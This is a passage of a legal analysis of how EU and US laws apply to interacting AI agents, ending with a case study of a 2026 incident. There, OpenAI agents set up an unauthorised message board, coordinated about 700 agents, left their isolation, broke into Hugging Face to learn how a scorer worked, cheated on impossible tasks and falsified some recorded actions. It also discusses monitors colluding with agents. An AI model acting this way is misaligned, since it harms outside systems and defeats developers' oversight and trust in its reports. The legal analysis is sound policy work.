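The manufacturer does not seem to be a deployer of Y's agent, even though the agent acted on its order. Jones Walker's *Label Me This* (2026) explains that, under the final guidelines on Article 50, a deployer takes responsibility for the decision to use a system and for how it is used. A company that commissions an advertising agency without deciding whether or how the agency uses AI is therefore not a deployer. A manufacturer that buys transport from Y seems to be in the same position. Each agent thus has a provider and a deployer, but the combination of agents has neither.

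Who has which role makes little difference here, because buying freight is not a high-risk purpose and none of the three agents is a safety component of a product. X, Y and Z therefore owe none of the duties in Articles 9, 13 to 15, 72 and 73. Article 50 adds no duties either, because the agents dealt only with one another, so the AI Act does not prohibit delivering the castings on Wednesday.

Z's agent could be high-risk if the carriers were self-employed drivers and the agent chose among them by scoring their past conduct, because Annex III also covers systems that allocate tasks to workers based on their individual behaviour. The scoring would trigger the duties, and the misunderstanding about "urgent" would still not affect the classification.

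Or suppose that X advertised its agent as able to handle any business task, including hiring. On the Commission's reading, the whole product could be high-risk, and once the rules apply, X would have to analyse the agent's interaction with other AI systems where relevant. That analysis might reveal some failures between agents that X can fix on its own. For example, X could notice that jobs marked "urgent" kept arriving late and make its agent send a date instead, without needing Y's logs.

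### Emergent risks, fragmented visibility, siloed reporting

Nugteren identifies three difficulties in applying the Act's high-risk rules to agents from different companies. One is emergent risk, which is harm that agents cause only when they interact, even though each is safe on its own. A provider cannot test every pairing, but now that agents from different companies connect easily, it will find it harder to claim under Article 9 that it could not have foreseen these interactions. The law therefore requires some testing of them, but nobody has yet said how much.

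Agents that learn from their interactions make it harder to tell when the Act requires a new assessment. The Act requires one after a "substantial modification", which suggests a change at a definite moment, such as a software update, but an agent with a memory may change slightly after every exchange. Nugteren wants guidance on when these small changes together amount to a substantial modification.

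Each provider sees only its own system's interactions. Suppose ten ranking agents from ten providers all consult the same reference-checking agent, which marks people down for career breaks. Each provider might see a few low rankings that seem isolated, while someone with all ten sets of records would see a pattern of discrimination. The Act has no mechanism for providers to pool what they find, and they may not be able to work out which other agents took part. Deployers could demand better records when they buy an agent, but Nugteren notes that they have no standard way to specify what they need or to check afterwards that they got it.

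Incident reporting has the same weakness. Each provider reports an incident based on its own logs, and those reports may go to authorities in different countries. The developer of an underlying model reports separately to the EU's AI Office, so it is possible that no authority receives a full account of the incident.

Even a complete record of what agents did can be hard to interpret. Nugteren cites a 2025 study by Zhang and colleagues, who tested whether AI models could work out from complete logs why a group of agents had failed at a task. The best accuracy was 53.5% for identifying the responsible agent and 14.2% for identifying the exact step. Human experts needed more than 30 hours and several rounds of discussion to label the failures, and they marked 15% to 30% of the cases as uncertain. Newer models may well do better, but a provider investigating an incident under Article 73 will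 often lack complete logs.

An outside researcher might notice a pattern that no single provider can see, such as agents from several companies rejecting the same group of people. Nugteren objects that the draft guidelines on Article 73 give users, researchers and civil society no way to report such observations. The Act itself partly fills this gap, because Article 85 lets anyone with grounds to suspect an infringement complain to a market surveillance authority. But Article 85 doesn't cover cases where agents cause harm together without any company having committed an infringement.

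### How far the Act can stretch

Those who consider the Act flexible enough have a reasonable case. Lawmakers used broad terms such as "reasonably foreseeable" and "where relevant", which can require more of companies as they learn more about agents. The Commission proposes to treat linked agents as one system without amending the Act. Article 82 also lets authorities order measures against a high-risk system that complies with the Act but still endangers health, safety or fundamental rights. An authority that discovered a dangerous combination could therefore act without first proving a breach.

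Nugteren partly agrees. She proposes carrying out most of her recommendations through guidance, technical standards and extra expertise at the AI Office, though she also suggests considering an addition to the list of high-risk uses. But the Commission and the standards bodies have not yet supplied most of the necessary detail. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing updated in October 2026, lists one published harmonised standard, on quality management, with the rest still in development.

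The opposing view is that the Act's roles are too fixed for agents. The Act assigns duties to the provider and deployer of an identifiable system, and the provider assesses that system's purpose before sale. After sale, agents can form a new combination in seconds, for a purpose that none of their providers chose. The Commission can interpret "system" broadly in guidelines, but guidelines cannot oblige Z to give X its logs or make either responsible for a combination that neither assembled.

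The flexible reading is convincing when one company builds or connects the agents, because that company can test them together and the Act gives it a legal reason to do so. The objection is stronger when agents interact across companies, especially if they choose one another during a task. Even then, the fixed roles are only part of the problem. Everyone in the castings example had a clear role, and the high-risk rules still did not apply. Better guidance on who counts as a provider would not make those rules apply.

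### Other EU laws

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) also applies whenever agents handle personal data, whether or not the AI Act treats them as high-risk. A company that processes data on another's behalf needs the other's authorisation before it brings in a further processor, and it must pass on the same data protection duties by contract. If a recruitment agent sends a candidate's file to an agent it has just found in a directory, the recruitment agent's operator may break these rules. People also have a right, with exceptions, not to be subject to significant decisions made solely by automated means, however many agents contributed. The GDPR may change. Arthur Cox's *Horizon Scanner* (2026) reports that the Council, which represents the member states, has agreed its position on simplifying the EU's data protection and cyber reporting rules.

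The Cyber Resilience Act sets security requirements for products with digital elements, including software. Manufacturers must take care that components from other suppliers do not compromise their product, and must limit the harm that the product can do to services on other devices and networks. Most of the Act's duties apply from 11 December 2027, but manufacturers have had to report actively exploited vulnerabilities and severe security incidents since September 2026. The Act may not cover agents that a company offers only as an online service. Competition law can apply if agents collude, and product liability law can apply if a defective agent injures somebody. In the castings example, data protection and cybersecurity law add little because the agents needed hardly any personal data and nobody attacked them.

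## What must developers check about how their models behave with other AI systems?

Article 55 of the EU AI Act applies to providers of general-purpose AI models with systemic risk, which are the most capable models and could cause harm on a large scale. Unlike the high-risk rules, which depend on a system's purpose, Article 55 applies whatever a customer builds with the model. Steptoe's *EU AI Act Obligations for GPAI Models Now Applicable* explains that the Act presumes a model is in this class if its training took more than 10^25 floating-point operations (individual calculations). The Commission can also designate a model as having systemic risk.

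Article 55 has applied since 2 August 2025. It requires the provider to evaluate the model with state-of-the-art methods, including adversarial testing, in which testers try to make the model misbehave. RGPD's *Obligations of providers of general-purpose AI models with systemic risk* reproduces the text, which also requires the provider to assess and mitigate systemic risks, "including their sources", from the model's development, release or use. The provider must also report serious incidents and protect the model from theft.

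Article 55 doesn't mention other AI systems, so a provider has to consult the more detailed Code of Practice to find out whether it must test its model alongside them.

### What signing the Code does

The *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* sets out ten safety and security commitments for providers of models with systemic risk. Samwald, Bengio and colleagues were among the independent experts who drafted the Code, which the Commission published in July 2025.

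Signing the Code is voluntary. A provider that signs and follows it can use it as evidence of compliance with the EU AI Act's *Article 55*, but that evidence is not conclusive. According to the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025), signatories will also have less paperwork and more legal certainty. Article 55 still applies to providers that don't sign, and requires them to demonstrate "alternative adequate means of compliance" unless they follow a harmonised European standard.

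As of April 2026, the Commission listed 28 signatories, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. xAI signed only the Safety and Security chapter. Meta and the Chinese developers DeepSeek and Alibaba were not on the list. Many of the smaller signatories have no model in the systemic-risk class, so the Safety and Security chapter has no practical effect on them.

### Collusion as a source of risk

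Under Measure 2.1 of the Code, a signatory must always assess four specified risks:

- helping people to carry out chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear (CBRN) attacks;
- loss of human control over a model;
- large-scale cyberattacks;
- harmful manipulation of large populations or powerful decision-makers.

It must also look for other systemic risks to health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society. To do this, it compiles a list of possible risks, analyses the nature and sources of each, and decides which are systemic.

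Appendix 1.3.2 lists model tendencies that could give rise to systemic risk, including "colluding" with other AI models or systems and "mis-coordination or conflict" with them. These are the three multi-agent failures that Hammond and colleagues described. The appendix also lists "lawlessness", meaning that a model acts without reasonable regard to the legal duties a person in its position would have. An agent that fixed prices with a competitor's agent would show both collusion and lawlessness. Appendix 1.3.3 adds interactions with other AI systems as a possible source of risk, and counts other AI models among the tools whose availability can create risk.

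A signatory therefore has to consider collusion when it assesses other risks, such as people losing control of its model, but it does not have to treat collusion as a separate risk.

A signatory could list widespread price-fixing by agents as a systemic risk, since the Code's examples of possible risks include harm to economic security. But a systemic risk must be specific to the capabilities of the most advanced models. A provider could argue that price collusion doesn't qualify, because the German petrol stations' pricing software was far simpler than a language model. The opposing argument is that agents able to negotiate in ordinary language could collude in markets too complicated for simple software. The provider makes this judgement first, but it must explain its reasoning in a report to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models.

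### What a signatory must test

For each systemic risk it identifies, a signatory must run evaluations of the model's "capabilities, propensities, affordances, and/or effects". The "and/or" allows a signatory to test what a model can do without testing what it tends to do. The evaluations must include open-ended testing for unexpected behaviour and emergent properties. Samwald and colleagues list simulations and red-teaming among the possible methods, but they don't mention any test that needs more than one agent.

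Appendix 3.2 comes closer to requiring one. It covers elicitation, which means bringing out everything a model can do or is inclined to do, so that a test doesn't underestimate it. At a minimum, the signatory's elicitation must match the skill of the people who might misuse the model and the setting in which the signatory expects customers to use it, including the surrounding software and tools.

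Suppose a developer plans to sell its new model inside a programming product, where an orchestrator divides each job among twenty copies. Cyberattacks are one of the four specified risks, so the developer has to test for them. Testing one copy alone would not match the expected use. Appendix 3.2, most naturally read, requires the developer to run its cyber tests on the orchestrator and the copies together. The same applies if the developer knows that customers already run similar models in groups and can't rule out a similar use of the new one.

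The rule about misuse could also cover attackers who combine models, as in the experiment by Jones and colleagues, even when the second model belongs to another company. If the developer's risk scenarios include such attackers, its tests should too. But the developer writes those scenarios itself, and the Code requires only an "appropriate" number of them at an appropriate level of detail.

Collusion matters most for the risk of loss of control, because a developer may use one AI model to monitor another. Signatories must report any use of a model to oversee or evaluate models. If a developer relies on a monitoring model to keep the risk acceptable, Appendix 3.3 requires it to test how well that safeguard works, taking into account whether anything has circumvented or subverted it. The safeguard could obviously fail if the monitor colludes with the agent, or merely has the same blind spots.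 This is probably the closest the Code comes to requiring a test for collusion.

Qualified independent evaluators must also test the model, unless it is similar to or safer than one already assessed, or the signatory searched early for evaluators but failed to appoint anyone suitable.

### What it may leave untested

Suppose that after release, a bank connects agents running on the new model to agents running on a competitor's. The developer never planned this and hasn't heard about it. Appendix 3.2 covers integrations that the developer plans or considers for its model, and those it knows about from similar models, so it would not require the developer to test the bank's combination beforehand.

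Monitoring after release may not reveal the problem either. A signatory must monitor its model inside any AI systems that it provides or deploys. It has more choice with systems run by others, for which the Code's suggested methods include collecting user feedback and watching public forums. If the signatory learns of a material change in the model's use or integration that undermines its reasons for calling the risk acceptable, it must update its report to the AI Office.

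The Code's limits on acceptable risk also favour testing one model's abilities. For each of the four specified risks, a signatory must define measurable tiers based on capabilities, and "may additionally" include propensities. It must also decide which safeguards each tier requires. A developer could therefore set a tier for models that can carry out a certain kind of cyberattack without setting one for models that tend to collude.

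Measure 5.1 requires appropriate safeguards but largely lets signatories choose which ones to use. It suggests "techniques to enable safe ecosystems of AI agents", such as ways to identify models, specialised communication protocols and incident monitoring tools. This is the Code's most direct reference to agents working together, but it is only an example, so a signatory that keeps the risk acceptable by filtering the model's outputs does not have to use these techniques.

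The Code may require more than this suggests. Evaluations must be at least state of the art, which the glossary defines as "the forefront of relevant research, governance, and technology". If researchers develop good tests of collusion, signatories may have to adopt them even if the text doesn't change. Samwald and colleagues also call for interpreting the Code by its purpose as well as its wording. This argument is convincing when a developer already expects groups of agents to increase one of the four specified risks. It doesn't extend to a failure like the late castings, because a manufacturer losing two days is not a systemic risk, however good the available test is.

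### Incidents and internal use under the Code

A signatory must report a serious incident to the AI Office if its model's involvement led "directly or indirectly" to the harm, or if the signatory suspects with reasonable likelihood that it did. After learning of its model's involvement, the signatory has two days to report a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death, and fifteen for other serious harm to health, property, the environment or fundamental rights.

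The report must describe the chain of events, and the analysis of causes must cover the inputs that led to the model's outputs. When agents work together, those inputs may be messages from another company's agent. A signatory that can't explain those inputs must record what is missing, but the Code gives it no right to see the other company's logs.

The Code covers a model's whole life, including development before release, and its definition of use includes the signatory's own use. The Act is less clear about models used only inside the company. IAPP's *Top 10 operational impacts of the EU AI Act* reads the Act as regulating only models placed on the EU market, and as excluding those used for research, development or prototyping before then. A developer that ran thousands of agents on a model it never released might therefore argue that Article 55 had never applied.

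### Three American statutes

The frontier-model laws of California, New York and Illinois share much of their wording. California's is in force, and the other two take effect on 1 January 2027.

All three apply to frontier developers, meaning those that have trained, or begun to train, a general model using more than 10^26 operations, ten times the EU's presumption threshold. The heaviest duties fall on large frontier developers, which together with their affiliates had revenue above $500 million in the previous year. A company that only builds an agent on someone else's model has no duties under any of them.

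The statutes address catastrophic risk, which AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) defines as the risk that a frontier model will materially contribute to a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion in property damage. The model must contribute in one of three ways: by giving expert-level help with a CBRN weapon; by carrying out, without meaningful human oversight, a cyberattack or an act equivalent to murder, assault, extortion or theft; or by evading its developer's or user's control.

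None of the three laws mentions several agents acting together, and the definition excludes many of the ways they might cause harm. Price-fixing is not on the list of acts. Gradual harm spread across thousands of small transactions is unlikely to count as a single incident. A fall in share prices does not count as property damage, so a crash like the one in 2010 would not qualify merely because investors lost money.

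The definition can still cover a joint attack. Suppose agents running on models from three developers break into an electricity network and cause $2 billion in damage. A model needs only to have contributed materially, so the definition covers the model that wrote the malicious code even if another model delivered it. But the laws exclude harm from a model "in combination with other software" if the model did not contribute materially. If the third model only translated messages between the other two, its developer has a good argument that the exclusion applies. The laws give no method for judging many small contributions that together cause a disaster.

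### California's SB 53

A large frontier developer must publish and follow a safety framework describing how it assesses and reduces catastrophic risk. By the time it releases a new model, it must also publish a transparency report summarising its risk assessments and the extent of outside evaluators' involvement. The law does not require an audit.

The framework must also describe how the developer manages catastrophic risk from its own use of its models, including the risk that a model gets around oversight. The developer must send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of this risk every three months, or on another reasonable schedule. These summaries are confidential, so an outsider can't check whether a developer has considered what its agents might do in groups.

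Frontier developers must report critical safety incidents within 15 days of discovering them. If an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must inform a suitable authority within 24 hours. Critical incidents include a model deceiving its developer to subvert monitoring, if this happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially greater catastrophic risk. Two agents jointly deceiving their monitor could meet this definition. Only the state's attorney general can sue, for up to $1 million per violation.

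### New York's RAISE Act

Pozza, Scott and White report that New York's governor signed the RAISE Act in December 2025 and a rewritten version in March 2026. The changes brought the act into line with California's law, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026).

The New York State Legislature's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, as amended, requires much the same framework, transparency reports and summaries on internal use as California's law, and does not require an audit. Unlike California, it requires a large developer to describe its procedures "in detail". Developers must report a critical incident within 72 hours, compared with 15 days in California. Penalties are up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one.

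The Act does not prevent a large developer from asserting that another person, entity or factor is responsible for the harm. This matters more when several companies' agents are involved, because a developer whose agent took part in a joint failure can argue that another company's agent was responsible. Making that argument does not excuse the developer from reporting the incident.

The Act also gives New York's Department of Financial Services broad power to make rules, according to Davis Wright Tremaine, so the state could add detail without passing another law. The department might require developers to explain how they test agents that work together, although the statute doesn't direct it to.

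### Illinois's SB 315

The Illinois House passed SB 315 by 110 votes to none (LegiScan, *IL SB0315*, 2026), and the governor signed it on 6 July 2026. It has the same definitions as the other two, also covers internal use, and sets a 72-hour deadline for reporting critical incidents. Large developers must have a framework from 1 January 2028.

The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* requires an annual independent audit of each large developer, starting on the same date or 90 days after the developer first qualifies, whichever is later. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) confirms that neither California nor New York requires one. The auditor must be competent in frontier model safety, have no financial interest in the developer, and see unredacted versions of all materials reasonably necessary for the audit. The developer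 must publish a summary of the findings and a redacted copy of the report within 30 days of receiving the report.

The audit covers the developer's internal controls and its compliance with the law's requirements on frameworks and transparency. It does not require the auditor to test the model. An auditor could catch a developer that promised in its framework to test groups of agents but never did. But a developer that made no such promise could pass the audit without running two of its agents together.

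### Developers' own frameworks

The state laws depend heavily on documents that developers write themselves. California's legislature noted in SB 53 that the major developers had voluntarily adopted safety frameworks, but not all of them reported consistently. All three laws now penalise a large developer for breaking its own framework.

If a developer promises in its framework to test fifty agents together before every release and then skips the test, California's attorney general can sue. There is no promise to enforce if the framework doesn't mention groups of agents. A cautious lawyer would advise against making the promise, so the laws may discourage the commitments that would be most useful for checking how agents behave together.

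Published frameworks have concentrated on what a model can do. The April 2025 edition of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework tracked biological and chemical capabilities, cybersecurity and AI self-improvement. It covered significant agents used only inside the company if they substantially advanced the frontier of AI capability. The September 2025 edition of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework set thresholds for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation and automated AI research, and took an exploratory approach to models that might undermine human control. Google DeepMind also extended its safety reviews to some large-scale internal deployments. Neither edition set a separate threshold for what agents do together, although either company could test a group of agents when measuring, for example, cyber capability.

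Developers can change these documents, but the state laws require a large developer to publish any material change and a justification for it within 30 days. The laws also require each framework to describe how the developer incorporates national and international standards and industry best practice. A recognised standard for testing agents together could therefore give developers a reason to address such testing.

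In the table below, "joint behaviour" means what two or more AI agents do when they interact.

| Instrument | Joint behaviour tested? | Internal use covered? | Incidents reported? | Outside audit? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 55 | Not mentioned | Unclear if the model is never released | Yes, without undue delay | No |
| Code of Practice (voluntary) | Collusion considered as a source of risk; no specific test | Yes, including development before release | Yes, within 2 to 15 days | Outside evaluators normally test the model |
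| California, SB 53 | Not mentioned | Yes | Yes, within 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | No |
| New York, RAISE Act (from January 2027) | Not mentioned | Yes | Yes, within 72 hours, or 24 if lives are in imminent danger | No |
| Illinois, SB 315 (from January 2027) | Not mentioned | Yes | Yes, within 72 hours, or 24 if lives are in imminent danger | Yes, every year from 2028 |
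| OpenAI and Google DeepMind frameworks (2025 editions) | No separate threshold | Partly | As the laws above require | As the laws above require |

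## Which laws applied when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face?

Laws against hacking, carelessness and misleading the public are much older than developers' new duties to test and report, and they apply to a company that runs AI agents as they do to any other. In July 2026, agents run by OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, broke into Hugging Face, and lawyers now have a real case to apply these laws to. It should be an easy one because OpenAI developed the agents and ran them on its own systems, so nobody has to divide responsibility among several firms.

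### The message board and the attack

The two fullest accounts appeared on 26 August 2026. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) summarises the company's longer technical report. The other is *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) by METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models. METR's team spent six days at OpenAI and received more than a thousand transcripts, but it had to rely on AI agents it calls "often-unreliable" for much of the reading. OpenAI could also redact non-public information from METR's report.

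According to OpenAI, the attack happened during an evaluation, after the unauthorised messages had begun in training. Some accounts instead place the attack in a training run. On 12 May, an agent in a training run left a note for other agents on an internal service they all used, although OpenAI had not enabled communication between them. By late May, one of OpenAI's teams had noticed both the messages and some forbidden internet access, but the leaders who dealt with an outage in early July did not know how far the messaging had gone. Staff rebuilt the service, which happened to erase the messages, and restarted the company's cybersecurity evaluations.

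The evaluation was ExploitGym, a set of tasks in which an agent must exploit flaws in software. OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents and meant them to work in isolation. On 8 July one of them started a new message board. By 13 July roughly 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on it, and about 700 had joined the attack on Hugging Face.

Most of the agents involved ran on a research model that OpenAI did not intend to release, although agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol also copied some private data. The Pennsylvania Attorney General's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI* therefore incorrectly states that OpenAI released an experimental model in July. Some of the laws below apply differently to a model that a company has not released.

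Coordination made an attack on this scale possible. Many agents had tasks that turned out to be impossible, and they pooled their efforts to cheat. METR found that together they reached milestones none could have reached alone. One agent handed out hundreds of assignments. Another wrote in its reasoning that it should not harm real systems, but went ahead after a different agent posted "GO" on the board. Some agents read the board and refused to take part.

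The agents had already worked out how to produce the answers, but they believed an automated scorer would also check how they had found them. METR concludes that they attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked. OpenAI's scorer did not check how answers were found, so the attack could not have improved their scores.

### Computer-misuse law and intent

The main American law against hacking is the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA). To prove its most general offence, a prosecutor must show that someone intentionally accessed a computer without authorisation and obtained information from it. OpenAI has admitted most of this, but the intention is missing because, according to an article on Mondaq, no human at OpenAI intended to hack Hugging Face. The staff intended their agents to attack only the test software that OpenAI had provided.

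A prosecutor might argue that the agents' intentions count as OpenAI's, because several agents recognised in their reasoning that they had no permission and carried on. If employees had written the same things at work, a court could well attribute their knowledge to the company. But American law has generally treated software as a tool of the people who use it, and a tool has no knowledge that a court could attribute to OpenAI.

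Cohen, Hockeimer and Smerconish (2026), in *AI Gone Rogue*, suggest that section 1030(a)(5)(B) of the CFAA offers a way around the problem. It covers a person who intentionally accesses a computer without authorisation and recklessly causes damage. They argue that OpenAI was plausibly reckless because it told a highly capable model to exploit vulnerabilities, disabled safeguards, and left a restricted connection to the outside world.

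This provision, however, requires intentional access; recklessness is enough only for the damage. Cohen and colleagues cite *United States v. Morris*, a 1991 appeal by the author of a program that copied itself across a network and disabled computers, and *Bowen v. Porsche*, in which a car maker's remote update allegedly damaged a customer's vehicle. Morris meant his program to enter other people's computers and Porsche meant to send its update, though neither had to intend the damage. OpenAI apparently intended neither the access nor the damage, so these cases help a prosecutor less than Cohen and colleagues suggest.

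Hugging Face could bring a civil claim under the same Act if it suffered enough loss, but it would have to prove a violation, including that the access was intentional. The Act also excludes civil claims for the negligent design of software, which would make it harder to base a hacking claim on a badly built agent.

An executive order of June 2026 directs the Attorney General to prioritise enforcing the CFAA against AI-assisted hacking. According to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*, Hugging Face had reported the intrusion to law enforcement before it knew who was responsible. Its chief executive later said that he saw no malicious intent by OpenAI. A lack of malice would not in itself be a defence, since the general offence requires intentional access, not malice. As of August, according to Cohen and colleagues, no court had decided how to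 measure intent when an AI system causes the intrusion.

British law may have a similar gap. Mishcon de Reya, a London law firm, thinks the agents' actions would ordinarily count as computer misuse, but that the Computer Misuse Act 1990 is less clear about someone who negligently or recklessly releases a system that acts this way.

### The first lawsuit

California has its own hacking law, which also covers anyone who knowingly and without permission "causes to be accessed" someone else's computer. That wording fits a company whose agents did the hacking. On 29 September 2026, a nonprofit, Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology (LASST), sued OpenAI on this basis in San Francisco.

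LASST also relies on a California statute in force since January, as Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofit Sues OpenAI Over Agents' Hugging Face Breach* (2026) explains. Under the statute, a defendant that developed or used an AI that allegedly caused harm may not argue that the AI acted autonomously. This removes OpenAI's most obvious defence, but LASST still has to prove that OpenAI acted "knowingly". At least one OpenAI team knew that agents had reached the internet in May, and the company resumed the evaluations anyway. That is good evidence of carelessness, but it doesn't show that anyone knew the agents would enter Hugging Face.

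LASST must also show that it has a right to sue. It says no autonomous agent has hacked it, but claims an injury under California's unfair competition law because its staff spent dozens of hours briefing regulators and the public instead of doing other work. The argument is reasonable, since the state's Supreme Court accepted in 2023 that an organisation can sometimes sue over resources it diverted to counter a threat to its mission. LASST wants an injunction against further unauthorised access, not damages. OpenAI calls the suit "completely without merit".

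Hugging Face would have been the natural claimant. California Political Review's *Advocates sue OpenAI over Hugging Face hack under California anti-hacking law* (2026) reports that LASST acted after Hugging Face indicated it would not sue, and after the chip maker Nvidia agreed to buy it. A law that relies on victims to enforce it can go unenforced because the victim has other priorities.

### Amazon v. Perplexity

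In another case under the same federal and state hacking laws, someone did send the agent to the computer it entered. Perplexity, an AI search company, offers a browser called Comet, whose agent can log in to a customer's Amazon account and shop. Amazon sued in November 2025. In March 2026 a federal judge in San Francisco granted a preliminary injunction, finding that Amazon was likely to show that Comet entered accounts with the customers' permission but without Amazon's.

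Perplexity appealed to the Ninth Circuit. The companies disagree about whose permission an agent needs. Amazon's position is that a shop may decide who accesses its site, even if a customer has sent them, while Perplexity sees the agent as just the customer's way of using her own account. Amazon can cite *Facebook v. Power Ventures* (2016), where the same court held that a company could not rely on users' consent to keep accessing Facebook after Facebook had told it to stop.

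Neither position would help OpenAI, because no user had sent its agents into Hugging Face and they got in partly with login credentials they had found. Perplexity plainly meant its agent to enter Amazon's site, so that dispute is about whether the agent was authorised. OpenAI's agents plainly had no authorisation, which leaves intent as the point in dispute. Even a complete set of rulings on shopping agents might therefore not settle how the law treats an agent that enters a system nobody told it to enter.

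### Negligence

A negligence claim does not require proof of intent. Hugging Face would have to prove that OpenAI owed it a duty of care and failed to take reasonable care, and that this failure caused a loss for which the law allows compensation.

OpenAI's report contains much of the evidence. OpenAI ran the evaluations without the safeguards it applies to its public products or the monitors that read agents' reasoning during many of its training runs. Later tests showed that using ChatGPT's ordinary software and instructions could reduce the models' tendency to compromise infrastructure more than a hundredfold. OpenAI says its current monitoring system would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach, but that comparison benefits from hindsight because the company improved its monitoring after studying this attack.

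A company that removes one safeguard, even for a good reason, has more reason to keep the others. OpenAI can reply that a test of dangerous abilities is useless if safeguards suppress them. It had also tested the isolated environment, and the agents escaped through flaws that nobody knew about. But it could still have monitored the agents without reducing their ability to hack.

The warnings OpenAI had before the breach may matter more. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) summarises the technical report as showing that OpenAI missed several signs and failed to act on them. Courts generally treat a company as knowing what its employees learn through their work, so it may not help OpenAI that one team noticed the messages in May and a different team handled the outage in July.

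A claimant does not have to prove that the agents coordinated, but coordination is relevant to what OpenAI should have foreseen. The earlier messages greatly weaken any argument by the company that nobody would expect isolated agents to organise themselves into a group of 700.

Hugging Face might not be able to recover its losses in a negligence claim. American courts often refuse compensation in negligence for purely financial losses, such as the cost of an investigation, unless there was also physical injury, property damage or a special relationship between the parties. Hugging Face would need to show that one of these exceptions applied, for example by establishing that interference with its systems counted as property damage.

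### Unfair or deceptive practices

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the main American consumer protection agency, can act against unfair or deceptive business practices without proving intent to hack. A practice is unfair if it causes or is likely to cause substantial injury to consumers, they cannot reasonably avoid that injury, and the practice's benefits do not outweigh it. A practice is deceptive if it is likely to mislead reasonable consumers about something that matters to them.

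The agency has used this power against companies that took poor care of customers' data. The Hugging Face attack is less like those cases because the direct victim was a business. An unfairness case would probably focus on Hugging Face's users and the risk to the public from further incidents. OpenAI says the attack exposed only limited private data and did not affect its own customers' data. For a deception case, the FTC would have to find a misleading statement, perhaps about how safely OpenAI tested its models.

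The FTC has subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI in its investigation of safety incidents. Curi (2026), in *The FTC demanded documents from AI giants over recent safety incidents*, first reported the news on 15 October, and CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* then reported the agency's confirmation. The subpoenas are more than 50 pages each and ask for records on safety incidents, safeguards, marketing and privacy, according to The News International's *OpenAI, Anthropic subpoenaed by FTC over AI safety incidents and consumer harms*. The FTC also plans to take testimony from senior executives. Its chairman, Andrew Ferguson, suggested in September that developers should be liable if agents they instruct in cybersecurity tests end up hacking someone. The subpoenas are demands for evidence and do not accuse either company of breaking the law.

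States can enforce similar laws of their own. In early August, 15 state attorneys general told OpenAI to preserve all its material on the intrusion, as MLex's *US state AGs tell OpenAI to preserve materials* (2026) reports. In late September, as part of a lawsuit it filed in June, Florida asked a court to block OpenAI from developing models without independent oversight.

California went further by suing OpenAI on 16 November. Khaleej Times' *California sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack, says it endangered the public* (2026) reports that the state's attorney general, Rob Bonta, alleges that OpenAI knowingly tested a dangerous product without adequate safeguards and misled the public. Bonta called the attack one of 80 known incidents. OpenAI replied that the suit singles it out over a problem that every major AI laboratory has identified.

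This is probably the most serious case so far. Unlike LASST, Bonta does not have to show lost staff time, and his complaint concerns what OpenAI's managers did, not the agents' intent. He could make the same complaint if one agent had carried out the whole attack. The FTC could too, although an order against OpenAI might in practice require it to watch for unauthorised channels between agents.

### Duties to report the incident

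Of the three state frontier-model laws, only California's SB 53 was in force in July. The attack injured nobody, and there is no sign that it did close to a billion dollars of damage, so most of the law's definition of a critical safety incident doesn't apply. The part that might apply covers a model deceiving its developer to subvert monitoring.

The agents tried to hide what they were doing. METR found that they had falsified some of the recorded actions in about 7% of the transcripts it evaluated, though only on a small scale. They were trying to fool a scorer, and OpenAI's lawyers could argue that a scorer is not a monitor. The law also exempts deception in an evaluation designed to provoke it, but ExploitGym tests hacking, so that exemption probably wouldn't apply. It is harder to establish whether the deception showed a materially greater catastrophic risk. If it did, OpenAI had 15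 days from discovering the incident to report it to the state. OpenAI traced the attack to its agents on 20 July and announced this the next day, but a public announcement does not replace a report to the state.

In the EU, the reporting duty in Article 55 of the AI Act might apply. Under the Code of Practice, which OpenAI has signed, the company would have had five days to report its model's involvement in a serious cybersecurity breach. It is uncertain whether the Act applies, because OpenAI never put the main model on the market. The AI Office has a better argument based on GPT-5.6 Sol, which played a smaller part, provided that OpenAI had already made that model available in the EU. The European Commission could not fine model providers until 2 August 2026, after the attack was over.

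An agent acting alone could trigger either duty. The number of agents might affect how serious the incident was, but neither California nor the EU makes unauthorised communication between agents reportable in itself.

### The AI Agent Accountability Act

On 30 September, a Senate subcommittee held a hearing on the attack. Its chairman, Senator Josh Hawley, said that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had declined an invitation to appear. Paul Ohm, a law professor at Georgetown, testified that existing laws might apply but that he expected "a lot of confusing case law" (Liu, 2026, *Senate Hearing Weighs Threats From Unrestrained AI Agents After OpenAI Hack*). He urged lawmakers to consider strict liability, which requires no proof of fault, when agents cause death, physical injury or damage to critical infrastructure. The hearing ended without agreement on what to do next (Krishnan, 2026,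 *Senators Press for Liability and Transparency After ‘Rogue AI’ Incident*).

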